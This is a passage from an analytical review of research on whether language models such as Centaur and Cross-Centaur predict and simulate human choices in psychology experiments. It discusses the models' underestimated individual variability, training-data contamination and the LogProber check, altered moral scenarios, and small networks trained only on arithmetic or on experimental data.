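where $n_F$ of the $n$ presses so far were F. If a participant presses F 70% of the time at random, the prediction settles at 0.7, which is the best possible forecast. Now let the program play by itself, pressing F with the probability it has just calculated. An early streak of F makes more F likely, and nothing pulls it back. Each run settles on some share of F, and that share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. The program predicted the participant well only because the participant supplied the preference.

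Language models also predict choices more accurately when they are given the participant's actual record. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested whether models could imitate a player who follows a fixed rule. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner did well when each prediction started from the correct history. They made more errors when they continued from their own output, partly because they followed the rule less reliably over a long run.

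Binz and colleagues ran open-loop simulations of Centaur on the horizon task, where players know how many choices they have left. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points (standard deviation 2.89) and people 52.78 (2.90). The researchers' equivalence test allowed a generous margin of three points, about one standard deviation. Centaur also used directed exploration, which means choosing the less familiar machine in order to learn about it, roughly as often as people did. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) describes human behaviour as a mixture of directed exploration and random exploration, in which people choose less predictably.

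In the two-step task, some of Centaur's runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as people's sessions do. Matching this variation is a stronger result than matching an average. In a third test, Centaur predicted what other players would do in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about an artificial agent. The original human participants had also predicted the agent less accurately than they predicted people.

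Other researchers got much less human-like simulations from Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it play two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these odds swapped after round 50. Centaur shifted only weakly to the machine that was now better. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random throughout.

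The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, which was not fine-tuned on human choices, predicted choices in this task less accurately than Centaur. But when it played alone, it switched machines more like the standard of comparison, an artificial Rescorla-Wagner learner. Perhaps fine-tuning taught Centaur to rely on a participant's past choices, which doesn't help when the model plays alone. The result shows that a model can predict choices better than another model but simulate them less well. Because the standard wasn't a group of people, it doesn't show how far either model is from human behaviour.

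Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the horizon task. In their simulations, the number of choices left didn't affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's, and Centaur's share of good choices didn't rise over the session, while people's does. This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, but the two groups looked at different statistics. Many ways of choosing earn about 53 points, so earning about as much as people do doesn't show that Centaur explores early and exploits later.

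Centaur made more errors than people on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A cognitive model with four parameters predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did. The models that Li and colleagues tested mostly did better than people on a version of the same test, so a pilot study that used a model in place of people could overestimate or underestimate human performance, depending on the model.

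### The right average with the wrong spread

One of the closest matches between people and a model in Li and colleagues' study was for loss aversion in the Iowa Gambling Task. The loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ averaged 1.10 for people and 1.17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's 120 runs all fell close to the human average, with a standard deviation of 0.0035, but people varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.15. Half of the people had a $\lambda$ below 0.59, meaning that they gave losses much less weight than gains, and a minority with high values pulled the average up.

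The fitting method pulls similar runs towards their common mean, so it probably makes Claude's runs look more alike than they are. But Li and colleagues used the same method for people, and the differences between people remained.

Results vary within a human sample because people differ from each other and because each person is somewhat inconsistent. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt reproduce only the inconsistency. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of choosing F, and these probabilities have mean $m$ and variance $v$ across people. The share of F in a session of $n$ choices then has the variance

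$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If people's probabilities of choosing F have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 ($v = 0.04$), their shares of F over 80 choices have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. A model that always chooses F with probability 0.6 has $v = 0$, and its shares have a standard deviation of about 5 points. A longer session makes the mismatch worse, because the chance variation in shares shrinks towards zero while the variation due to differences between people doesn't.

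Some models' choices vary even less than chance would produce. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models by telling them to pick between two actions with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showing them their earlier picks. Google's Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 sequences. A fair coin would split evenly in about a quarter of such sequences. When Gemma couldn't see its earlier picks, it chose one of the actions 74% of the time. Seeing them made the split even, but only because Gemma alternated between the actions, which made each choice predictable from the one before.

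Too little spread also distorts experiments that compare groups, because Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose people rate a product 5.0 after one advertisement and 4.6 after another, with a standard deviation of 1. Then $d$ is 0.4, and a researcher needs about 100 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a model reproduces both averages but has a standard deviation of 0.2, $d$ rises to 2.0, and about six people per group would seem to be enough.

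Errors this large do occur. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, had several leading models simulate the participants of published social science experiments. On average, the models' estimates of $d$ differed from the human values by 1.25 to 3.9, depending on the model. For Chiron, a model they trained to reproduce published averages and standard deviations, the error was 0.22 on experiments that weren't in its training data. Training can therefore largely correct the lack of spread, at least for experiments of this kind.

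### Predicting a particular person

Binz and colleagues tried to remedy this by telling the models who each participant was, but doing so had almost no effect on prediction. They placed a short interview before each Psych-201 transcript, in which the participant gave their age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where these were known. The effect ranged from a $d$ of −0.02 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was similarly small in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

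Such facts may still be informative. The prompt also included the participant's earlier choices, which soon become better evidence about that person than their age. The description would be most useful for the first few responses, which make up a small part of the average. But a simulated participant has no earlier human choices to draw on, so a test on first responses alone would be more relevant to people who want to replace participants with models.

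Descriptions based on behaviour also have mixed effects. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) built profiles from how people had played one kind of economic game and used them to simulate groups in another. Profiles from public-goods games, where players decide how much to give to a common pot, improved the simulation of a game about requesting money. But profiles from the money game made the simulation of public-goods games worse, even though they too were based on how people had played.

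Raw records of behaviour seem more useful. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), models predicted a person's actions better when given that person's history than when given someone else's or none. But the simulated users drifted towards a positive, polite average and were less blunt and emotional than the real ones.

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a person's choices in one task help to predict the same person's choices in another. Its public dataset covers 591 people and 12 tasks in four categories: bandits, trade-offs such as risk against reward, tasks about finding structure, and social games. Each person did six tasks, three from each of two categories.

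The study compared post-trained Qwen3 models, without further tuning, with two fine-tuned models. One is a new "Centaur", made for the study by training Qwen3-8B on Psych-101. The other, Cross-Centaur, is that model after further training on pairs of tasks done by the same person. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) for held-out people when the earlier task came from another category.

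| Model | Bandits | Trade-offs | Structure | Social games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-8B | 0.865 | 0.754 | 0.834 | 1.208 |
| Untuned Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 1.159 | 0.959 | 1.294 | 1.563 |
| Untuned Qwen3-14B | 0.883 | 0.735 | 0.819 | 1.181 |
| Centaur (Qwen3-8B version) | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.875 | 1.204 |
| Cross-Centaur | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.809 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur did best in all four categories. The new Centaur did worse on trade-offs and structure than Qwen3-8B, the untuned model it was made from, so training on other people's choices in single tasks doesn't reliably help here. How far Cross-Centaur leads the untuned model is uncertain, because Qwen3-8B scored much worse in another test in the same paper, between 1.34 and 1.76.

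Asking Qwen3-8B to reason before predicting made its predictions worse in every test. The typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice fell from 0.40 to 0.29, and the 14B model's predictions got worse too. Overconfidence is a likely cause, since in Liu and colleagues' study, reasoning turned models' predictions about gambles into all-or-nothing answers.

To check that Cross-Centaur used information about the individual, Asano and colleagues replaced the person's earlier task with somebody else's. They conclude that the model's gains depend on having the right person's record, but their detailed results support this mainly for related tasks. When both tasks came from the same category, the swap raised the NLL by 0.036 on average, and by 0.075 for trade-offs. When the categories differed, it raised the NLL by only 0.002. Cross-Centaur's lead in the table above must therefore come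 mostly from training on other people's responses to these tasks, and hardly at all from the individual's record.

As in Psych-201, the prompt also included the participant's earlier choices in the current task, so choices from the other task could add less information. How people gamble may also be only weakly related to how they share money, in which case no model could do much better.

Cross-Centaur still underestimates how much people differ. In a bandit task with two options, the researchers calculated each person's regret, which is how far their score fell short of the best option's expected score. The regret implied by the model's predictions correlated with the real values at 0.84, so the model ranked people well, but its predicted values varied less than the real ones. A researcher could use such a model to guess who will do badly at a task, but it would understate how badly the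 worst performers do.

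## Could the human results already be in the training data?

Most developers don't publish the text they use to train language models. So when a model predicts what people chose in an experiment, outsiders can't tell whether it inferred the answer from the task or learned it from its training data. Researchers call a model contaminated if its training data contain the test material or reports of the results.

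Psychology is especially open to this problem. *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) points out that psychological tests are generally older than the tests computer scientists write for AI, so they have had more time to spread across the web.

Llama 3.1, the model underlying Centaur, may have been trained even on the experiments that Binz and colleagues held back to test Centaur. They kept the magic-carpet, three-option bandit and logical-reasoning studies out of the fine-tuning, but those studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024.

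### How the answers could get in

The raw data files may be in the training data. Psych-101 only includes experiments with public trial-by-trial data, so a program that collects web pages for training could have collected the files. A model that had memorised them would predict those participants' choices well, but its score would not measure how well it predicts anyone else's.

Untuned Llama can't have memorised all the data, because its NLL would then be close to zero instead of 0.58. A model could still predict choices without a theory of choice if it had memorised only the share of people who picked each gamble, which the choices13k data include. But the models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted those shares worse than a constant forecast did, so they evidently hadn't memorised them.

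Since 2024, anyone has been able to download most of Psych-101, although Binz and colleagues restrict access to the test participants' transcripts. Newer models trained on recent web text may therefore have been trained on thousands of sessions in exactly the format of the test, much as Centaur was. This is one possible reason the later Qwen base models predict people better than the earlier ones. The methods section of the Psych-201 paper by Binz and colleagues describes no check for contamination.

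Published reports are a more likely source, since papers, textbooks and blogs describe the famous effects, often with percentages. If a model answers a Kahneman and Tversky problem as most people do, it may just be applying descriptions of that problem in its training data. A close match with human answers would then show that the literature describes people accurately and that the model can apply the description. Treating the match as new evidence for the effect would count the original experiment twice.

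People also reveal their choices in ordinary text, outside experiments. They explain on forums why they sold their shares, ask for advice about job offers and post records of games. A good fit that came from such text would be more interesting, because it would show that everyday writing contains enough information about human choice to predict behaviour in a laboratory, perhaps even in experiments that nobody has run yet. It still wouldn't show that the model chooses the way people do. A sports journalist may be good at predicting where a footballer will aim a penalty without going through the same process as the footballer.

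Finally, developers train assistants on people's ratings of answers. In a study of moral judgement, a rater's approval is close to what the psychologist wants to measure, so a match between the assistant and the participants may only show that raters and participants have similar opinions. In studies of slot machines and bets, approval is a poor guide to what people do, and post-training mostly makes models worse at predicting it. Base models aren't trained on ratings, so ratings can't be the main reason they predict people well. Ratings may still have a small indirect influence, because some of the text used to train base models now comes from assistants. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of where models' statements about themselves come from, reports that the open text collection Dolma contains assistant transcripts.

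### The check in the Centaur paper

Binz and colleagues used LogProber, a method that Yax and colleagues introduced, to look for memorised text. LogProber checks only the question, not the answer, because a model can be confident of an answer it has never seen. For example, nearly any model can continue the sequence 178178178. Predicting the exact wording of a question without having trained on it is much harder.

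The method first computes a running total of the log-probability that the model gives each word of the text, based on the words before it. If the model gives every word of a twenty-word text a probability of 0.2, the total falls in a straight line, by 1.6 per word, to about −32. If it gives the first three words a probability of 0.05 each and the rest 0.99, as it might with a famous quotation, the total drops to about −9 and then stays almost level.

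LogProber then fits a curve to the running total:

$$f(x) = -A\left(1 - e^{-Bx}\right)$$

Here $A$ sets how far the curve eventually falls and $B$ sets how soon it levels off. A high $B$ suggests memorised text. The published values make sense if the total is divided by the length of the text and $x$ runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. On that reading, 95% of the fall happens in the first tenth of the text when $\log B = 3.38$, compared with 25% when $\log B = 1$ and 18% when $\log B = 0.37$.

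Yax and colleagues measured $\log B$ for an early Llama model with seven billion parameters, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The average $\log B$ was 3.38 for the seven classic puzzles and 0.37 for seven new ones with the same structure. When they trained a model on the new puzzles and their answers, thirty times each, the average for those puzzles rose from −0.43 to 3.50.

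Binz and colleagues applied the method to every experiment in Psych-101, using the prompt up to just before the participant's first choice. They treated a $\log B$ of 1 or more as a sign of possible contamination and found no evidence of it. They based this threshold on their own reading of the earlier results. Yax and colleagues set no cutoff for $\log B$ and warn that the score is hard to interpret without similar texts for comparison.

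The result makes it unlikely that Llama had memorised these prompts word for word. But Binz and colleagues wrote the transcripts themselves, simplifying where they thought it appropriate, so many of the sentences probably didn't exist when Meta collected Llama's training data. A model could have memorised the original paper and still assign low probabilities to the words of the transcript. And since the prompts stop before the first choice, the check can't detect memorised choices.

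LogProber also can't detect whether a model has learned the finding itself. The training data may include many descriptions of how people explore in the horizon task, none of which shares a sentence with the prompt. Yax and colleagues showed a similar limitation by training a model to produce the answers to the new puzzles but not to predict the questions. The model became very accurate, but LogProber detected nothing. When they trained a model on the questions alone, LogProber gave high scores but accuracy didn't improve, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has learned the answers either.

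Random payouts would be a better test for memorised data. In many bandit games a computer draws the payouts at random, so knowledge of human behaviour doesn't help to predict them. If a model predicts a past participant's payouts better than anyone could from knowing the rules of the game, it has probably memorised the data.

### Asking for the result itself

Another approach is to ask the model what a study found. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did this as part of a project in which AI agents reanalysed published data. The project gave the model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. It flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's $d$. The project's results were largely the same after this check.

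The test counts some lucky guesses as memorization. If true effects were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random guess in that range would be close enough about one time in ten. The test also misses a model that has memorized only the direction of an effect, which is often enough to predict what most people chose.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires and found strong contamination for popular ones such as the Big Five Inventory, a personality test. The models had memorised questions and could adjust their answers to reach a target score, so they had learned something about the scoring. These are questionnaires rather than choice experiments, but the result shows that a model can learn more about a test than its wording.

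### Altered and new problems

If a model relies on a remembered answer, a small change that reverses the right response should catch it out. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in each of 30 published moral scenarios and had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions, from −4 for extremely unethical to 4 for extremely ethical. Here are four of the changes and the average ratings before and after:

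| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly *neighbor* → *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

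Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, untuned Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 for the altered ones.

The fall in the correlations is less dramatic than it looks. People's ratings of the original scenarios cluster tightly around 3 for good deeds and −3 for bad ones. By my calculation from the published averages, just sorting these scenarios into good and bad gives a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings. A model could therefore get a high correlation without memorising the ratings or making subtle moral judgements. Many of the altered scenarios have ratings between the two clusters, so sorting them into good and bad isn't enough to match people's ratings closely.

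The small shifts in the models' ratings are better evidence of a real fault, but memorization may not be the cause. A model might respond too little to changes in single words in any text. Researchers could test this by writing new scenarios, keeping them off the web, and altering them in the same way as the published ones. If the models' ratings adjust properly to changes in the new scenarios but not in the published ones, memorization is the likely cause.

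Marantz and Plonsky came close to testing models on new choice problems. They generated lotteries described in words and collected the human choices themselves, so their models are unlikely to have seen either. Recall of specific results therefore can't easily explain why the untuned model predicted the majority's choice so often.

Recruiting new participants doesn't by itself rule out that the human results are in the training data. Li and colleagues did so, but for tasks such as the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists have written about for decades. Publication after the model's training data end doesn't rule it out either, because the experiment may repeat a well-known effect or its preprint may have been online earlier. The cleanest design would be to record the model's predictions before collecting any human data, and to choose problems where people are expected to respond differently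 from what the textbook effect predicts.

### Searching the training data

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words.

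Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for matching wording, but no single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in the post-training data, although Olmo's developers had tried to remove such material. The developers have since fixed this. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, so contamination varies a lot from test to test.

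They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of the MuSR problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it hadn't seen. In a more realistic experiment, where duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests.

The search covered coding and reasoning rather than psychology, but the same could happen with human choices. A model that has read many standard problems about gains and losses may predict people's choices well on a new problem of the same type but badly on unfamiliar decisions. If so, changing the amounts of money in a classic problem would be a weaker test than it seems.

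Binz and colleagues included Olmo 3 among the model families they scored on Psych-201, so researchers could do a similar search for psychology experiments. They could look for descriptions of each experiment and its results in the training data, then check whether Olmo predicts the well-documented experiments better. They would have to account for famous experiments often having large, simple effects, which are easier to predict anyway.

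Finding a text in the training data doesn't prove that it influenced the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that the way the OLMo 2 base model described itself stayed about the same over four trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), even though assistant transcripts in the training data were expected to change it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which deliberately added test questions to a small model's training data, reports that the effect of minor contamination almost completely disappeared.

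### When does the source matter?

For forecasting, it may not matter that a model learned about people from text. Human experts do too, and we don't trust their forecasts less because they have read the literature. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for using simulations to choose which experiments to run. They had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments published in 2022. One of these tested whether people take more risks in fighting an epidemic when the options describe lives lost instead of lives saved. In the original study, people decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader.

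GPT-4o's simulated participants reproduced the results of all three individual experiments. In groups, the simulated and human effects pointed in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Coin flips would match at least five 11% of the time. The original study had found that discussion didn't significantly weaken the biases, so anyone who knew the individual results could have predicted the group results by assuming no change. A model that has only learned the literature could still be quite useful for choosing which experiments to run.

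Zhu and colleagues also used human answers to correct the model's errors. If a model predicts an effect of 12 percentage points in a large simulated sample but overestimates the effect by 4 points among the human participants, the corrected estimate is 8 points. In their tests, adding simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from a human sample that overrepresented certain groups. The correction works regardless of where the model's knowledge came from, unless its training data included the answers of the people in the human sample. The model's errors would then be unusually small for those people, and the correction would be too small for everyone else.

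The source also matters when researchers use a model's accuracy on published experiments to judge how well it will predict new ones. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature. A model that remembered the results of 60% of such experiments and guessed the rest with a coin flip would be right 80% of the time on published experiments but 50% of the time on new ones. I don't think recall on that scale is likely, but the 78% figure doesn't rule it out.

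A model that has learned from the literature may also repeat its mistakes. Failed replications are useful for testing this because people's later behaviour differed from the published claim. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, simulated the participants of 14 studies, nine of which other researchers had replicated successfully. The models' F1 scores for predicting which studies replicated, which balance false alarms against missed cases, ranged from 55% to 77%. If the score counts successful replications as the cases to find, a rule that always predicts success would get 78%. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models can distinguish what people do from what papers claim. The replications were also public, so even a high score could have come from training on reports of them.

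Predicting human choices accurately isn't enough to show that a model shares a mechanism with people, because the model may have read about the results. Suppose a model that decides as people do would match a famous result 90% of the time, and so would a model that had only read about it. A match then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. On a well-chosen altered problem, the first model might still match people 90% of the time but the second only 30%, in which case a match would triple the odds in favour of a shared mechanism.

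Altering the problems does much less to rule out the possibility that a model learned from ordinary text how people choose. Such a model should often predict people's choices on the altered problems too, whether or not it decides as they do. To test that explanation, researchers have to know or control what the model was trained on.

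## What do models with known training data show about where a match comes from?

Researchers can be sure what a model was trained on if they train it themselves. The most direct experiment would be to train the same large model on different collections of text and compare how well each version predicts people's choices. Itzhak and colleagues call this kind of experiment "costly and unrealistic", but it takes little compute with small networks.

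### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, began with the sums that a perfectly rational chooser would have to do. For a gamble, that means working out the expected value from the payoffs $x_i$ and their probabilities $p_i$:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i\,x_i$$

For money that arrives later, it means shrinking each payment by a discount factor $d$ for every unit of time $t$, which gives the present value:

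$$PV = \sum_t d^{\,t}\,x_t$$

One of the study's examples is a choice between \$80 in 30 days and \$13 now. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the \$80 is worth about \$59 today, so a rational chooser would wait. Both calculations multiply amounts of money by numbers between 0 and 1, so a network that learns one has mostly learned the other.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that practice at these sums, with realistic numbers, might be enough to make a network represent money and probability much as people do. They generated a million equations such as 30\*0.79−261\*0.83=−192.93 and trained Arithmetic-GPT, a network of about 10 million parameters, to predict each next symbol. It is technically a language model, but it was trained only on numbers and arithmetic signs, so it can't have learned from descriptions of how people choose.

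They made four versions of the training data. In the "uniform" version, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. In the "ecological" version, the numbers followed frequencies earlier researchers had estimated from English phrases about probability and from payments out of British bank accounts. About 60% of the probabilities in this version are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% in the uniform one, and an amount of 100 appears about a ninth as often as an amount of 10. The other two versions used the same two sets of numbers but corrupted the answers by randomizing their signs.

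Arithmetic-GPT can't choose between gambles. To compare it with people, the researchers froze its weights, entered the calculation for each of the two options and for the difference between them, and recorded the last layer's activity for each calculation as an embedding of 320 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict people's choices from the three embeddings. Zhu and colleagues did the same with Llama 3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model, without tuning it further, and gave it either the equations or descriptions in words.

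A regression on 960 numbers can fit a lot of noise. One of the four sets of human choices covers only 270 problems, and a small neural network trained directly on that set explained 98% of the variance in the problems used to fit it but only 50% in new ones. The table therefore gives results for held-out problems. The large set of gambles is choices13k, without the rounds in which people got feedback.

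| What the regression used | Gambles, large set | Gambles, small set | Money now or later, small set | Money now or later, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological numbers | 57.7% | 51.7% | 57.1% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 56.4% | 46.3% | 56.7% | 81.5% |
| Ecological numbers, spoiled answers | 38.5% | 33.6% | 55.3% | 68.3% |
| Uniform numbers, spoiled answers | 38.5% | 21.9% | 51.1% | 54.0% |
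| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 33.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, descriptions in words | 54.0% | 35.0% | 52.7% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, equations | 38.6% | 20.8% | 54.9% | 87.6% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 50.3% | 58.7% | 84.9% |

Arithmetic-GPT, with 10 million parameters, did better on gambles than a network with 70 billion and came close to the network trained directly on people's choices. Prospect theory explained 51.5% of the variance in the large set of gambles and 54.2% in the small one. The standard formula for delayed money, which Binz and colleagues also used in the Centaur study, explained 53.4% and 36.1% in the two sets of delayed choices. Zhu and colleagues fitted and tested both formulas on the same problems, but that matters little for formulas with so few parameters. Arithmetic-GPT was clearly ahead on both large sets, while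 prospect theory did at least as well on the small set of gambles.

The most useful comparison is with the untrained network, whose weights were random. A regression on its embeddings still explained 33% of the variance in the large set of gambles and 50% in the large set of delayed choices, where the formula for delayed money explained less. So a good part of the fit comes from the regression, which was trained on thousands of human choices. Training the network on arithmetic raised the variance explained to 58% for gambles and 84% for delayed choices.

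Fitting also made a large difference for Llama. When the researchers asked it to choose, without any fitting, the probabilities of its answers explained 14% of the variance in the large set of gambles and 3% in the large set of delayed choices. An untuned model can evidently contain plenty of information that helps predict people's choices even when its own choices don't resemble theirs.

### Do real-world frequencies matter?

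Zhu and colleagues conclude that prediction was best when the training numbers followed the frequencies found in the world. The ecological version beat the uniform one in all four columns, but by only 1.3 and 2.2 percentage points on the large sets, and the differences on the small sets are within the margin of error. Corrupting the answers in the ecological version lowered its score by 19 and 15 points on the large sets, so learning to calculate mattered far more than which numbers the network was trained on.

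A further test varied the frequencies of probabilities and amounts separately, in nine combinations. For gambles, all nine explained between 55.5% and 57.7% of the variance, and the realistic combination explained the most. For delayed choices, the best result (85.9%) came from amounts that were much more skewed towards small values than the bank payments. The results for delayed choices are also harder to interpret because the study treats a yearly discount factor of 0.85 as equivalent to a daily factor of 0.99, which compounds to less than 0.03 over a year.

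Another possible reason for the small advantage of realistic numbers is that the network trained on them was also better at arithmetic. On uniform test problems, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the network trained on uniform numbers. Comparing the two networks at a point in training where they calculate equally well would separate the possible explanations.

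The better evidence for frequencies comes from the embeddings of single numbers, without using human choices. Zhu and colleagues took the embeddings of probabilities, amounts and discount factors, reduced each set to one dimension, and fitted the usual behavioural curves. For probabilities, the curve had a $\gamma$ of 0.58, very near the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from their students. The match for money was looser, with exponents of 0.42 and 0.45 instead of 0.88, and a loss aversion of 1.4 instead of 2.25. The embeddings also jump in places where the fitted curves are smooth. Still, the curves bend in the human direction, and do so more than those from the other training sets and from Llama. A plausible reason is that a network trained mostly on small amounts has to distinguish 5 from 10 far more often than 205 from 210, so it represents small amounts as further apart.

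Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, applied the same idea to whole problems instead of single numbers. They had Claude 2, an early model from Anthropic, invent about 10,000 problems in which one quantity predicts another, such as calories and weight, and supply plausible data for each. About three quarters of the relationships were straight lines, and most sloped upwards. They then trained small networks on these problems, with no human guesses in the training data. When people had to extend a pattern of dots beyond the range they had seen, the network trained on Claude's problems predicted their answers with a mean squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a network trained on relationships researchers had chosen by hand.

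For sorting tasks, Jagadish and colleagues fitted only one number per participant, which sets how consistently choices follow the network's output. The human data could therefore contribute far less to the match than in a regression on 960 numbers. The results were mixed. In one experiment, their network best described an estimated 43% of people, against 41% for an older theory. They also report that six classic sorting problems have the same order of difficulty for the network as for people, but the published error rates don't support this. People made about half as many errors on the second problem as on the third, fourth and fifth, while the network made slightly more errors on the second than on those three.

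Anyone can inspect these training problems, but a language model generated them, and its own training text is undisclosed. Jagadish and colleagues compared the problems with collections of real data and found similar statistics. Still, the problems may partly reflect what people write about the world instead of how the world is. If people's expectations shaped the problems, a network trained on them would predict people better for that reason. Training a network on the real data alone would be a cleaner test.

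### One possible source, or the actual one?

Arithmetic-GPT shows that training on arithmetic, plus a regression fitted to human choices, is enough for a fairly good match. Ordinary language models may match people for a different reason, and the results for Llama suggest that they do for gambles. Its embeddings of the equations explained 39% of the variance in the large set, hardly more than a random network's did, while its embeddings of the verbal descriptions explained 54%. If arithmetic were the main source of the match, the equations should have worked about as well as the descriptions, as they nearly did for delayed choices. Llama was also poor at the arithmetic itself, getting the whole-number part of the answer right in only 21% of the uniform problems and 39% of the realistic ones.

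Real-world number frequencies could still influence ordinary models. According to Benford's law, 1 is the first digit of about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections, and 9 is the first digit of fewer than 5%. About 29% of amounts between 10 and 100 would begin with 1 if they followed the bank-payment curve used for Arithmetic-GPT. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports a similar skew in the open training text of the OLMo models. It also reports that six open-weight models favour small digits on problems designed to have evenly distributed answers. Digits alone can't show whether these frequencies shape how a model values money.

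A regression can also pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested for this in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They had it make 3,000 choices between gambles, found the pattern of internal activity that best predicted its preferences, and then added or subtracted that pattern while the model was choosing. Adding it made Gemma take more risks and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious, so the pattern affects its choices. The experiment tests why Gemma chooses as it does, not why people do, but the same method could test whether the curves in Arithmetic-GPT's embeddings affect its answers.

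Some of the same researchers also changed the training target while keeping the network the same. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen model for reasoning in writing and then predicting the percentage of people who chose each gamble. When they replaced the human percentages with the choices of a rule that maximises expected value, the written reasoning changed to fit those choices. The reasons a model gives for human choices can therefore come from the data it is rewarded for matching, even with the same original training text.

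### A model trained only on experiments

CORE was trained only on human behaviour, which Arithmetic-GPT's training left out. Binz and Schulz built this network in 2026 from established ideas about memory and learning, and describe it in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. They trained it from scratch on the 137 experiments in Psych-201 in which people respond by pressing buttons, so its training data included no novels, web pages or forum posts. It has about 450,000 parameters, whereas Centaur has 70 billion.

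CORE takes a transcript as a sequence of speech sounds and stores information about them in a memory, which is a square table of numbers $H$. At each step, four things happen. The old contents fade a little. The network looks up what the memory predicts for the current situation, compares that with the actual input $x_t$, and stores the difference. Written as one equation, the update is

$$H_t = H_{t-1}A_t + B_t\,(x_t - H_{t-1}A_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

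where $A_t$ contains the forgetting factors, $B_t$ the learning rates, and $k_t$ is a key, a kind of address under which the memory stores the new information. The network calculates all three from the current input, so how much it forgets and learns depends on context. Six layers of such memories sit on top of each other, and the last one gives a probability for each button.

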